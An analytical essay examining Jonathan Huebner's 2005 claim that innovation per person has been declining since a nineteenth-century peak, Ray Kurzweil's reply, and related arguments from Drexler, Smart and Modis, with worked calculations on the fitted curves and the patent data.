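# Ray Kurzweil's reply to Jonathan Huebner's claim that innovation is declining

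## Huebner's 2005 claim and how he calculated it

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* that the number of important technological innovations per person peaked in 1873 and has fallen since. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who thought innovation was speeding up, replied that year that Huebner's list of innovations was arbitrary and measured nothing.

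Kurzweil, born in 1948, became known for his work on optical character recognition, speech synthesis and electronic keyboards. From his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* onward, he had argued that technology builds on itself, so that its capabilities and its pace of change grow exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Huebner was much less well known. He had a doctorate from Iowa State University and worked on navigation technology at the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, but he did his research on innovation alone and without funding. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), an article for *New Scientist*, reported that the research began with his long-standing impression that advances were arriving later than predicted. He wondered whether technology might have a limit.

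### What he counted

Huebner distinguishes between physical and economic limits on technology. Some things are physically impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. Others are possible but not worth the money, and his example is a canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic. The world would reach the economic limit of technology once it had developed everything worth the cost of developing. Huebner expects this to happen before the world reaches any physical limit, and his article deals only with the economic limit.

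To judge how close the ceiling is, Huebner measures the rate of innovation over time. He defines this rate as the number of important technological developments per year divided by the world population, and interprets it as the inventiveness of an average person. The figures are small, so he gives them per billion people.

Huebner took his list of technological developments from Bunch and Hellemans (2004), *The history of science and technology*, a 776-page reference book that runs from the first stone tools to the first robot surgery. He counted 8,583 events in it and kept the most recent 7,198, which begin in 1453, after what he calls the Dark Ages. He gave every event equal weight, so Gutenberg's movable type, listed under 1454, adds as much to the tally as the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer listed under 2002. The book also covers subjects besides technology, including archaeology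 and biology, and Huebner himself cites Newton's calculus when he explains a high point in the late seventeenth century. In practice, his "technological developments" are the events that Bunch and Hellemans chose to include.

Huebner divided the number of these events by population and averaged the results by decade. The rate peaked around 1845, then declined through the twentieth century, with dips during both world wars. He had not expected this decline, given the spread of education, the advances in science and the invention of the computer. The twentieth century produced more events than the nineteenth, but population grew by a larger proportion.

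### Why a limit should produce a bell curve

A falling rate of innovation does not by itself show that a limit exists, so Huebner argues for one by considering what the rate would look like in two hypothetical worlds.

The first case is a world with a ceiling on technology and a constant population. At the dawn of civilization, the rate of innovation is close to zero because people have little to build on. It rises as technologies accumulate, peaks halfway to the ceiling, and then declines toward zero without reaching it. Plotted over time, the rate forms a bell curve. Huebner described the later stage to Adler by comparing technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches are fields such as transportation and energy. He suspected that people had already found most of these and that mostly twigs and leaves remained.

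If technology has no limit, or one too distant to matter, innovation keeps accelerating. Each new technology gives inventors more to build on, so people become ever more productive at inventing, and the rate of innovation per person should grow exponentially, apart from minor disturbances such as wars and economic cycles. This is close to Kurzweil's view, and a century-long fall in the rate per person would contradict it.

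The inference from a falling rate to an approaching ceiling is weaker. It holds only if nothing else could have lowered the rate for that long. Huebner does not rule out other causes, and at the end of his article he asks readers whether there were any.

### The fitted curve

Real population has not been constant, so Huebner adjusts the bell curve. He begins with the standard Gaussian form, in which a constant divided by the curve's width sets the height of the peak. He then assumes that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, presumably because more people would work through the available technology sooner. Putting the two together gives

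r = k1 · P^k2 · exp(−k3 · [P^k2 · (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the rate of innovation in events per year per billion people, t is the calendar year and P is the world population in billions. Huebner chose the four constants by least squares, that is, by finding the values that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

- k1 = 15.11 sets the height. It is the rate the formula gives for the year μ if the population is exactly one billion.
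- k2 = 0.3078 sets how strongly population matters. At zero, population would drop out and the curve would be an ordinary bell.
- k3 = 0.00001732 sets the width. With one billion people the standard deviation of the bell is about 170 years, and with 6.5 billion it is about 96.
- μ = 1832 is the center of the underlying bell. Population growth pushes the actual peak later, to 1873.

For example, the formula can be applied to 2004, when world population was 6.49 billion, according to FRED's *Population, Total for World*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. Raising 6.49 to the power 0.3078 gives 1.778. Multiplying that by the 172 years since 1832 gives about 306. Squaring 306 gives about 93,600, and multiplying that by k3 gives 1.62. The exponential of −1.62 is 0.198, so the rate is 15.11 × 1.778 × 0.198, or about 5.3 events per billion people.

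Huebner used population estimates by McEvedy and Jones, which the U.S. Census Bureau table he cites gives as 1.2 billion people in 1850 and 1.625 billion in 1900. Interpolating between them gives about 1.4 billion for 1873. The last column below multiplies the rate by the population to give the total number of events in the year.

| Year | Population (billions) | Events per billion people | Events per year |
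|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1980 | 4.44 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.49 | 5.3 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.14 | 2.8 | 23 |

Huebner's claim that innovation peaked in 1873 refers to the number of important events per person each year, not the world total. The rate per person fell by two thirds between 1873 and 2004, but the world produced about 50% more important events in 2004 than in 1873. On the fitted curve, the yearly total rose until about 1980 and then fell, returning to its 1873 level by 2024.

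The date 1873 also deserves less weight than it usually gets. It is the peak of the smooth curve, but in the data the decade with the most events per person came almost thirty years earlier. The curve is also very flat near its peak, so the formula gives about 16 events per billion people for 1860, 1873 and 1890.

Huebner's curve drops below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages, in 2024. If world population follows a U.S. Census Bureau projection from the 2000s, which reaches 7.96 billion in 2025, the formula falls below three between 2023 and 2024, as he reports. He told Adler that this was the "dark ages point", but added that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages. His caveat is sound, because a medieval world of 200 to 250 million people, at three events per billion, produced less than one important event a year, compared with 23 for 2024.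 Adler also gives the rate in 2005 as seven per billion, equal to that of 1600. The formula reaches seven in about 1993 and is nearer five by 2004, so Adler's figure probably reflects the data for the 1990s rather than the end of the curve.

### From the curve to 85% of the limit

The best-known number in the article is Huebner's estimate that by 2004 the world had developed 85% of all the technology that will ever be worth developing. He projects 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038.

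Huebner multiplies P by r to get the number of events in a year, then sums this over all time, past and future. He takes the total as the economic limit. The level of technology in any year is the sum up to that year as a percentage of the total. A rough version of this calculation, using the Census Bureau's population figures and holding population near its 2050 level afterward, gives about 8,600 events. About 7,300 of them fall before 2004, which matches Huebner's figure of 85%. That leaves about 1,300 important events from 2004 onward, fewer than Bunch and Hellemans record for the twentieth century alone.

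This ceiling follows from Huebner's assumption that the rate of innovation traces a bell curve, and no one has observed it. The area under any bell curve is finite, so fitting the curve to the data only determines how large the ceiling is. Someone who doubts that the rate will decline as Huebner's curve shows has no reason to accept the 85% figure.

Another problem is that his adjustment for population makes the economic limit depend on population size. If population is constant, the area under the formula for r is about 6,400 events per billion people, whatever the population, so a steady world of two billion would have twice the economic limit of a steady world of one billion. Huebner could defend this by arguing that a larger market makes more inventions worth their cost, but he does not, and that argument fits poorly with the idea of a tree with a fixed number of branches.

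For comparison, Huebner also fits an exponential curve to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873 and extends it forward. This curve grows by about 0.7% a year, doubling every hundred years. In his view, it diverges noticeably from the curve with a ceiling from the middle of the twentieth century, but the gap was still modest when he wrote. His exponential equation gives about 90% of the supposed limit in 2004, against 85% for the curve with a ceiling. The gap becomes large later, with 114% against 95% in 2038. In 2005 one could hardly distinguish the two models by the accumulated total of events, and nearly all the evidence for a limit lay in the falling rate per person.

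### The patent series

Huebner knew that his event list depended on subjective choices, so he added a second measure based on exact counts. He divided the number of patents the US Patent Office issued to US residents each year by the US population. Using only one rich country also avoids a problem with dividing by world population, since much of the world lives in poor, fast-growing countries that contribute little to new technology.

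This rate of invention peaked in 1916, 43 years after the peak in the world series. It then declined overall, despite what Huebner calls a noticeable upswing in the 1990s, the last decade of the data. He concludes that the series looks more like a bell curve than exponential growth.

The second half of that conclusion is easier to accept than the first. Subtracting grants to foreign residents from all grants in the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), a later edition of the table Huebner used, leaves about 41,900 patents for US residents in 1916, 43,200 in 1985 and 93,800 in 1999. These counts include designs and plants, so they are slightly higher than a count of inventions alone. With the US population at roughly 102, 238 and 279 million in those years, the rate fell from about 410 patents per million people to 180, then rose to about 340. The fall of more than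 half between 1916 and 1985 is inconsistent with an exponential curve, but the near doubling by 1999 is also inconsistent with a bell curve well past its peak.

Huebner could explain the upswing by saying that people may patent more without inventing more. But if patenting habits can produce a rise of that size, they could also have produced the decline after 1916, and the patent series would no longer be an independent check on the event list.

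### The defenses in the article

Huebner anticipated the objection that a list of important events is subjective, and he answered with an analogy to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. If people didn't know the prices of goods and had only a historical list of important products, the choice of products would be subjective. But the number of products per person would still indicate something about economic health, though less than GDP does, as long as the compilers applied the same criteria throughout. He argues that a list of inventions can likewise be useful without being objective.

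This seems right for a consistent bias, such as a fondness for astronomy, which would raise or lower the whole curve without creating a peak. But the argument depends on the bias staying consistent over time, and Huebner does not test whether Bunch and Hellemans judged the 1990s by the standard they used for the 1840s.

In his other defenses, Huebner argues that his measure, if anything, understates the decline. Had he divided events by world GDP per person instead of population, the measure would have fallen 2.55 times further over the century, because GDP per person rose by a factor of 9.62, from $850 in 1900 to $8,175 in 2000, while population grew by a factor of 3.77. He thinks dividing by spending on education would probably give a similar result. He lacked world figures for this, but US spending on education rose from 3.3% of GDP in 1949–50 to 7.7% in 2001–02. This shows that the world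 was putting more into each innovation by several measures, but not that it was producing fewer innovations. On Huebner's own curve, the rate of innovation rose for most of the twentieth century.

Huebner also argues that the recent decline would be steeper if the list left out minor entries. Bunch and Hellemans have 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. The first flight demonstrated new technology, but many of the later ones were at best small improvements. The example is fair, but removing these entries would have little effect, since they make up only about 4% of the roughly 900 events his formula gives for those 23 years. They also cast doubt on his first defense, because Bunch and Hellemans may not have applied the same criteria throughout if they gave one vehicle dozens of entries.

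### A limit of the brain

Near the end of the article, Huebner suggests that the same data could also mean that the human brain is near its limit while technology is far from its own. He writes that people now receive far more information than they can process, and that sending them more will not make them more inventive. His conclusion names both explanations and does not choose between them.

An economic limit on innovation would apply to any inventor, because who thinks of an invention doesn't change whether it is worth its cost. A limit of the human brain, however, would apply only as long as people invented unaided. Huebner therefore lists some inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again: technologies that filter and prioritize information, ways to improve the capacity of the brain, a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence, and artificial intelligence.

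## What Kurzweil answered in 2005

Kurzweil's direct reply to Huebner is two sentences long, and Adler quoted it in *New Scientist* on July 2, 2005. Kurzweil said Huebner had used an arbitrary list of about 7,000 events with "no basis as a measure of innovation". He added, "If one uses arbitrary measures, the results will not be meaningful." Kurzweil's website carried a short summary of Adler's article, which repeated the quotation and added nothing to it.

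Kurzweil objects here to the list of events rather than to Huebner's calculation. If the events do not measure innovation, neither the division by population nor the choice of curve matters. Kurzweil does not explain why the list is arbitrary. One could argue that chroniclers undervalue recent work because its importance is not yet clear (recency bias), or that the compilers' interests shaped what they included (selection bias), but he makes neither argument in the quotation.

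Kurzweil (2005) does use the term "selection bias" in a note in *The Singularity Is Near*, published that September, but he uses it to explain why the physicist Theodore Modis combined many lists of milestones instead of relying on his own. The book's chapter of replies to critics opens with a list of thirteen criticisms, and a decline in innovation is not one of them. In October, Bailey (2005) contrasted Huebner's view with Kurzweil's in *Creative Accounting*, a short article for the magazine *Reason*. He named the growth of the internet and the falling costs of DNA sequencing and computing as Kurzweil's evidence, but he quoted nothing from Kurzweil about Huebner. A fuller answer has to come from Kurzweil's general theory, most of which he had worked out before Huebner's article appeared.

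### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay by Kurzweil (2001), is the fullest short statement of the theory. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and he thinks both speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. His book gives computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers to design computers, and the software worked out many of the details. People also spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.

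The essay includes a simple model of this process for computing. Let V be the power of computers per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c1 · W and dW/dt = c2 · V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1 · c2 · W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so both W and V double at regular intervals. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, and assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to spending multiplied by V. This produces what he calls double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

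He fits a curve of this kind to twentieth-century machines. In year t, a sum of $1,000 buys

10^(6 · 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

calculations per second. The doubling time on this curve is about four years in 1900, just over two years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. This is roughly in line with his verbal summary, in which computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end.

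The model's growth is exponential because Kurzweil assumes that new knowledge arrives in proportion to the knowledge people already have. If each advance instead made the next one harder to find, so that knowledge grew in proportion to the square root of existing knowledge, it would increase only with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall toward zero. Huebner had considered the feedback Kurzweil assumes when he described a world without a limit on technology, and he thought the historical record ruled it out. The two men disagree about whether accumulated technology helps inventors more than the depletion of good ideas hinders them. Kurzweil's equations cannot settle this, because he starts from the assumption that it does.

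### Why Kurzweil expects no overall ceiling

Kurzweil accepts that any single method eventually reaches a limit. Its progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then level as the limit nears. At that point researchers have a strong incentive to find a replacement, and he calls the switch to a new basic method a paradigm shift. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors, which already had a market in portable radios, then replaced the tubes in computers. By Kurzweil's count, computing had used five methods by 2005: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to reach its limit before 2020 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

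This is also his answer to Ilkka Tuomi, an innovation theorist who said in Adler's article that exponential growth is rare in the real world and "usually ends when it starts to matter." Kurzweil would agree that this is true of a single method, but he thinks that a series of S-curves, each higher than the last, can add up to lasting exponential growth.

Huebner's model is also an S-curve, because the running total of a bell curve is S-shaped. But Huebner draws one S-curve for all technology, while Kurzweil draws one for each method and expects another to follow. In terms of Huebner's tree, Kurzweil expects that there will always be another major branch. His best evidence is that computing has switched methods four times without its progress slowing. That is a good record, but it comes from one field and does not show that every field will have a new method to replace the old one.

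### Two claims about the pace of technology

The law of accelerating returns contains two claims that are easy to confuse. Kurzweil writes that the power of information technology, measured by price-performance, speed, capacity and bandwidth, doubles about every year. He also says that the rate of paradigm shifts is doubling every decade.

Huebner's count directly contradicts Kurzweil's claim about paradigm shifts. Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes paradigm shift as "also called innovation", which is roughly what Huebner tried to measure. Kurzweil's book equates the whole twentieth century with about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, which makes the pace in 2000 five times the century's average. Huebner's formula gives about 36 important events worldwide for 2000, against an average of about 34 a year for the century. Per person, the rate in 2000 was only about half the century's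 average.

Their forecasts differ even more. Kurzweil expects the twenty-first century to see about 20,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. He presumably gets this figure by doubling the pace every decade and counting each decade at its final speed, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 14,800. Huebner's curve implies that only about 1,300 more important events will ever occur after 2004.

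Kurzweil could reply that paradigm shifts are much bigger than most of the events Huebner counts. His examples of paradigm shifts are written language and the computer, and a routine space shuttle mission is much smaller than either. This objection would be more specific than calling the list arbitrary, but he would still need separate evidence that paradigm shifts are becoming more frequent.

Part of his evidence is that people adopt new technologies faster than they used to. In the book, the telephone took about half a century to reach significant use, while the cell phone took about a decade. In a talk that November, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), Kurzweil gave the cell phone's time as seven years. The speedup is real, but it is much slower than his claim requires. The two inventions are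 about a century apart, and even using the seven-year figure, adoption time halved fewer than three times between them. Halving every decade would have cut fifty years to about eighteen days. Kurzweil does say that the acceleration has itself increased, so the halving time could have fallen to ten years by the end of the century despite the slower average, but these examples do not show that it did.

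Adoption times also measure how quickly people take up an invention once it exists, not how many inventions they produce per head, which is Huebner's rate. Huebner could accept that inventions now spread faster and still argue that this rate is falling. Kurzweil's other main evidence, a plot of key events from fifteen lists, is closer to Huebner's method and invites a similar complaint. The computer scientist Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends rest on an arbitrary selection of milestones.

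Huebner's count does not test the claim about price-performance, because people who compile histories of technology do not usually add an entry when a manufacturer halves the price of a chip. Computing could become a million times cheaper while the number of important events per person fell, so a steep fall in the price of computing does not refute Huebner. Kurzweil himself says that research budgets for computing have grown dramatically, so rapid progress there need not mean that each researcher is achieving more.

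### The trends he relied on in 2005

Kurzweil had already used price-performance against a critic in a 2003 reply to Tuomi. The measure is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which inventions matter. Anyone with the prices and specifications of two machines can compare them.

Kurzweil's book compares two computers he had used himself. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1967, he used an IBM 7094, which cost millions of dollars and ran at 250,000 instructions per second. In 2004 he had a $2,000 personal computer that ran at about 2 billion instructions per second. The newer machine was 8,000 times faster and about 1,000 times cheaper, so a dollar bought about eight million times as much speed.

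The table sets this beside other figures from the book and the November talk, with the doubling time that each pair of figures implies.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar | IBM 7094, 1967 | Personal computer, 2004 | 8 million times | 19 months |
| Transistors per dollar | 1 in 1968 | 10 million in 2002 | 10 million times | 18 months |
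| Cost of sequencing one DNA base pair | $10 in 1990 | 2 cents in 2004 | 500 times cheaper | 19 months |
| Internet nodes | Tens of thousands in 1985 | Tens of millions in 1995 | About 1,000 times | 12 months |

These changes are enormous and hard to reconcile with a general exhaustion of technology. But only the internet doubled every year. The other doubling times are close to a year and a half. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, while doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about 100.

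Kurzweil gets from eighteen months to about a year by counting more kinds of improvement. His 2004 computer also had about 2,000 times as much memory as the IBM machine, along with better software and a more powerful instruction set. Similarly, the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled every two years, but transistors also became faster and cheaper, and he calculates that the cost of one transistor completing one cycle halved every 1.1 years. Including speed as well as price is reasonable. But adding memory, software and instruction sets means deciding how much each is worth, so the measure loses some of the objectivity that made it better than a list of events.

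Kurzweil sometimes forecasts growth faster than yearly doubling. In the November talk, and again in an interview with the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a factor of about 34 million. Reaching a billion takes thirty doublings, or one every ten months on average, so the forecast requires growth to keep speeding up.

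The internet is his best example of a successful forecast. In the mid-1980s he noticed that the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, was doubling every year. Only a few thousand scientists used it then, but he reasoned that ten more years of doubling would multiply its users by about a thousand, for example from 10,000 to 10 million. He correctly predicted a worldwide network by the mid-1990s.

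The same example shows how much depends on when a trend ends. If the ten million nodes of 1995 had doubled every year, there would have been about 2.6 billion by 2003. Kurzweil's notes give 172 million web hosts for January of that year. He points out that hosts are only some of the nodes, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that wide suggests growth had already slowed. Also, the number of nodes measures adoption rather than how much capability a dollar buys.

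### Drexler's support and his concession

Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, raised a version of the objection when he spoke to Adler, and proposed an alternative to Huebner's method. He thought it more direct to track capabilities, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. This is more useful than Kurzweil's remark about arbitrary measures, because it gives researchers something to check. But Drexler added that "some have followed exponential trends, some have not."

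That concession weakens the support he gives Kurzweil. If some capabilities grow exponentially and others do not, a few fast-growing ones cannot show that technology as a whole is accelerating. Someone would have to choose which capabilities to track and how to weight them, which is close to the problem Kurzweil saw in Huebner's list.

Kurzweil admits a plateau in transport, the first capability Drexler mentions. Replying to critics who argued that heavy investment in old infrastructure had blocked innovation there, he said transport stopped improving largely because communication took over many of its purposes. His own staff, for instance, worked in different parts of the country and met online. He expected nanotechnology to bring the law of accelerating returns to transport and energy later, by making vehicles, solar panels and fuel cells very cheap. Huebner had used the same two fields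 as examples of main branches that people had already found. A plateau in transport fits Huebner's account at least as well as Kurzweil's, and the revival that would distinguish the two accounts was still a forecast in 2005.

Drexler also relied on a forecast. He said that no physical or economic obstacle ruled out desktop machines that build products atom by atom, though they would take many years of research. If he was right, Huebner had set the economic limit of technology too low. But the trends of 2005 could not show that such machines would be worth their cost.

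In the same reply about transport, Kurzweil writes that exponential growth applies "specifically" to the processing and movement of information. This is narrower than both his statement elsewhere in the book that the law applies to all of technology and the range of events Huebner counted. By Kurzweil's figures, the information technology industry grew from 4.2% of gross domestic product in 1977 to 8.2% in 1998. He expected the gap to close as information technology spread into other industries, and he told his audience in November that it would account for most of the economy by the 2020s.

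## Huebner's answers and whether the objections hold

Huebner's reply in *New Scientist* was to John Smart, not to Kurzweil. Smart was president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a Californian think tank. Like Kurzweil, he expected a technological singularity, a point at which change becomes too fast for anyone to predict what follows, and he put it between 2040 and 2080. Adler reports that Smart accepted Huebner's findings but argued that innovation only seems to be slowing, because it increasingly happens inside computers, where people do not see it. Making a modern car, for example, takes a great deal of computation that nobody would record as an invention.

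Huebner answered that it makes no difference whether humans or machines do the innovating. If the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, he said, "it is probably a minor event."

Huebner is right that it makes no difference to his measure whether people or machines do the inventing, since inventions by machines would raise the rate too. The rest of his answer is weaker because it judges importance by what chroniclers noticed, and his critics distrust that standard. Many improvements too small to list can add up to a large change. Bailey contrasts a Model T with a Toyota Prius, which use very different technologies, though a chronicler might list the automobile only once.

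Small improvements also went unrecorded in the nineteenth century, so Smart's objection holds only if the unrecorded share has grown a lot. Huebner's curve falls by two thirds between 1873 and 2004. For the true rate to have stayed level, chroniclers would have to miss two of every three events in 2004 that they would have recorded in 1873. Smart gave a reason to expect some growth in the unrecorded share but didn't estimate it, and he told Adler that "we're not measuring that very well."

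Smart also reviewed Huebner's article. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* page describes the review's subject as an apparent decline "independently observed by a small number of technology scholars", so an ally of Kurzweil thought Huebner's result was more than an accident of one list. In the review, Smart suggests that human innovation may level off as incomes rise, because people whose needs technology has met turn toward personal growth. This would explain the decline even if there were still plenty to invent. But when people want less, fewer inventions are worth their cost, so Smart's suggestion is closer to a reason for Huebner's economic limit than to an alternative to it.

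Smart's objection about patents is more concrete. He looked up more recent figures from the same agencies and found that patents per person had returned to 95% of their peak, which he dates to 1914. The upswing of the 1990s had continued, so a bell curve fits the series even less well.

### Modis's middle position

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestone lists Kurzweil used, disagreed with both men. He told Adler that the rate of change was at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind, and he expected the rate to decline over a long period, mirroring its slow rise.

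Modis and Huebner both use S-curves, but they put the midpoint at different dates. On Huebner's curve, the world had developed half of all worthwhile technology by about 1920, and what remained in 2004 was less than a fifth of what people had already developed. Modis put the midpoint at about the time he was speaking, so his forecast leaves more than five times as much still to come, relative to the past, as Huebner's does.

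Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, argues that every real growth process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He tries to estimate how much growth Kurzweil's trends have left by comparing the eventual ceiling with the level at the "knee" of the curve, Kurzweil's term for the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. He puts the level at the knee at 28% of the ceiling for world population if the explosion began around 1950, 10% for US oil production, and about 3% for the number of transistors on Intel's processors. In each case the ceiling is less than a hundred times the level at the knee. He applies this rule to supercomputers in 2045, when Kurzweil expects the singularity, and concludes that their power could grow by less than a further factor of 100, while Kurzweil's forecast requires a factor of more than 10^26.

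This rule is not very reliable. Modis himself points out that an exponential curve has no knee, because it grows at the same percentage rate everywhere and the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. His population figure drops from 28% to 8% if the explosion began in the seventeenth century instead of 1950. His argument is stronger when he says that we can't tell from an exponential pattern how long it will last. In a later book chapter, Modis adds that societies restrain runaway trends, as they did with deadly car accidents. If so, the pace of change could slow even if there were still technology left to develop.

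### Could the compilers have produced the decline?

Limited space could make a list show a decline that never happened. Suppose a book gives every year 30 entries, regardless of how much happened. World population rose from 1.625 billion in 1900 to 6.12 billion in 2000, according to the figures Huebner cites. The book would then show 18.5 events per billion people in 1900 and 4.9 in 2000, a 73% fall caused entirely by population growth. The table compares this with Huebner's fitted curve and with a rate that never fell.

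| Case | Entries for 1900 | Entries for 2000 | Rate in 1900 | Rate in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same space for every year | 30 | 30 | 18.5 | 4.9 |
| Huebner's fitted curve | 26 | 36 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| Constant rate per person | 26 | 96 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

Bunch and Hellemans gave some years more space than others, and on Huebner's curve their yearly entries rose by about 40% over the century. But the entries would have had to nearly quadruple to match population growth, and a one-volume history may not have room for that. It could not have recorded the acceleration Kurzweil describes. If important events had doubled every decade from 26 in 1900, there would have been over 26,000 in 2000 alone, about three times as many as Bunch and Hellemans list for all of history.

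Compilers faced with that many events would have to raise their standard for inclusion, but Huebner's defense of his list assumes that the standard stayed constant. This objection is better than Kurzweil's, though the 37 entries for space shuttle missions count against it. Compilers who were leaving out major inventions for lack of room would hardly have given 37 entries to one vehicle. If anything, their standard seems to have fallen, at least for spaceflight, and a falling standard would make a decline in innovation look smaller than it was.

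Recency bias could also explain the decline, since a book published in 2004 may include too few inventions from the 1990s. But it can hardly explain why the rate began to fall in the 1870s, because the compilers had well over a century of hindsight about those years.

The decline was slow at first. Huebner's formula gives 13.1 events per billion people for 1950, so nearly three quarters of the fall between 1873 and 2004 came after 1950, and over a third came after 1980. Excluding everything after 1980 as too recent to judge still leaves a fall of 43%, but excluding everything after 1950 leaves a fall of only about a fifth. Recency bias therefore only slightly weakens the claim that the rate peaked in the nineteenth century. It weakens the forecasts for 2024 and 2038 more, because they depend on how steeply the curve was falling at the end.

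Compilers could instead be biased toward recent events, because they remember those from their own lifetimes. If they included too many, the true decline was steeper than Huebner found.

### What agreement with other lists shows

It is hard to tell from one book whether its compilers were consistent, but one can compare their list with others, as Woodley (2012) did in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence and the Flynn effect*. He wanted to link innovation rates to changes in inherited intelligence, but the comparison does not depend on whether he was right.

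The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* summarizes Huebner's results. His series has a correlation of 0.865 with data from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Murray measured contributions to science and the arts partly by how much space encyclopedias give to individual people. Huebner's series also has a correlation of 0.853 with an index that a researcher named Gary published in 1993, using Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery.

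These figures are evidence against the charge that the list is arbitrary, at least in the sense of idiosyncratic. A list that reflected only the whims of Bunch and Hellemans would be unlikely to match data that other people had gathered for other purposes. Murray's data also help answer the objection about recency bias. As the online essay *Scientific stagnation* explains, Murray covered only achievements from before 1950 and judged them only by reference works written after 1950. He still found that science was most productive per person in the late 1800s, which supports Huebner's date for the peak.

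The correlation shows much less about the decline that followed. Murray's data stop in 1950, before most of the fall in Huebner's curve. Until then, Huebner's series mainly shows a long rise from the fifteenth century, and any two series that share such a rise will correlate strongly. Even a straight line rising from 1450 to 1950 has a correlation of about 0.95 with Huebner's fitted curve over those years, so a correlation of 0.865 cannot confirm that the rate fell.

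A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Gary found a roughly fivefold decline in innovation per person over a century in which population grew almost fourfold. That would mean the yearly total fell by about a fifth. Huebner's total rose by about half between 1873 and 2004. The two series can correlate well even if the yearly number of important inventions fell in one and rose in the other.

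Different compilers may also share a bias. If historians in general find the age of Edison more exciting than the age of the microchip, their lists will agree with each other and still mislead. Woodley tested another possible distortion by dividing the number of events in Bunch and Hellemans by the population of developed countries alone, and the result still correlated with Huebner's series. This partly answers the worry that population growth in poor countries produced the decline, but the test reuses the same list of events, so it cannot show that the list is sound.

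### Kurzweil's own event lists

Kurzweil opens *The Singularity Is Near* with event lists of his own, which he uses to chart major milestones in biological and technological evolution. One chart uses a single list and another combines fifteen. The charts plot each milestone by how long ago it happened and how long it was until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the value by ten. The points fall roughly along a straight line, with the gaps between milestones getting shorter toward the present.

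A common complaint is that such lists favor recent events. Suppose a compiler picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap between each event and the next is then nine tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points form a perfectly straight line. A compiler who chose events the same way in 1900 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900. In his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly argues that a singularity will always appear about to happen.

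Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, rejected an extension of his chart that Kelly had cited. He wrote that a straight line on a logarithmic time axis cannot validly be extended, and that the charts were only meant to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated. This is a valid reason to reject the extension, but it does not answer the complaint about recent events, because a compiler's preference for them could itself create the appearance of acceleration.

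Kurzweil answers that complaint by saying that many independent lists show the same pattern. Modis, who had collected fourteen of the lists, says they were not all independent. One came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. He says the other twelve lists heavily biased both. One source was a biology professor's class assignment, posted on the internet. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

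That leaves at most twelve lists. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the pattern. But all the compilers looked back from roughly the same date, so their agreement does not rule out a shared preference for recent events. The same limit applies to the agreement Woodley found for Huebner's series.

If Huebner's list is meaningless because someone had to choose its entries, as Kurzweil argues, then so are Kurzweil's own milestones. He could keep his charts and still reject the list by arguing that the two serve different purposes. His charts cover billions of years, and the acceleration over that span is surely real, since life existed for most of it without producing any technology. Huebner needs a much finer measurement, a change in the rate of innovation per person within about 130 years, and small inconsistencies in a list could distort it.

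That argument would defend the charts but make them useless against Huebner's claim, because they contain few milestones since 1873 and Kurzweil does not divide the number of milestones by population. Important events could have become more frequent over all of history while the number per person fell after 1873, and Huebner's own curve rises for four centuries before it falls.

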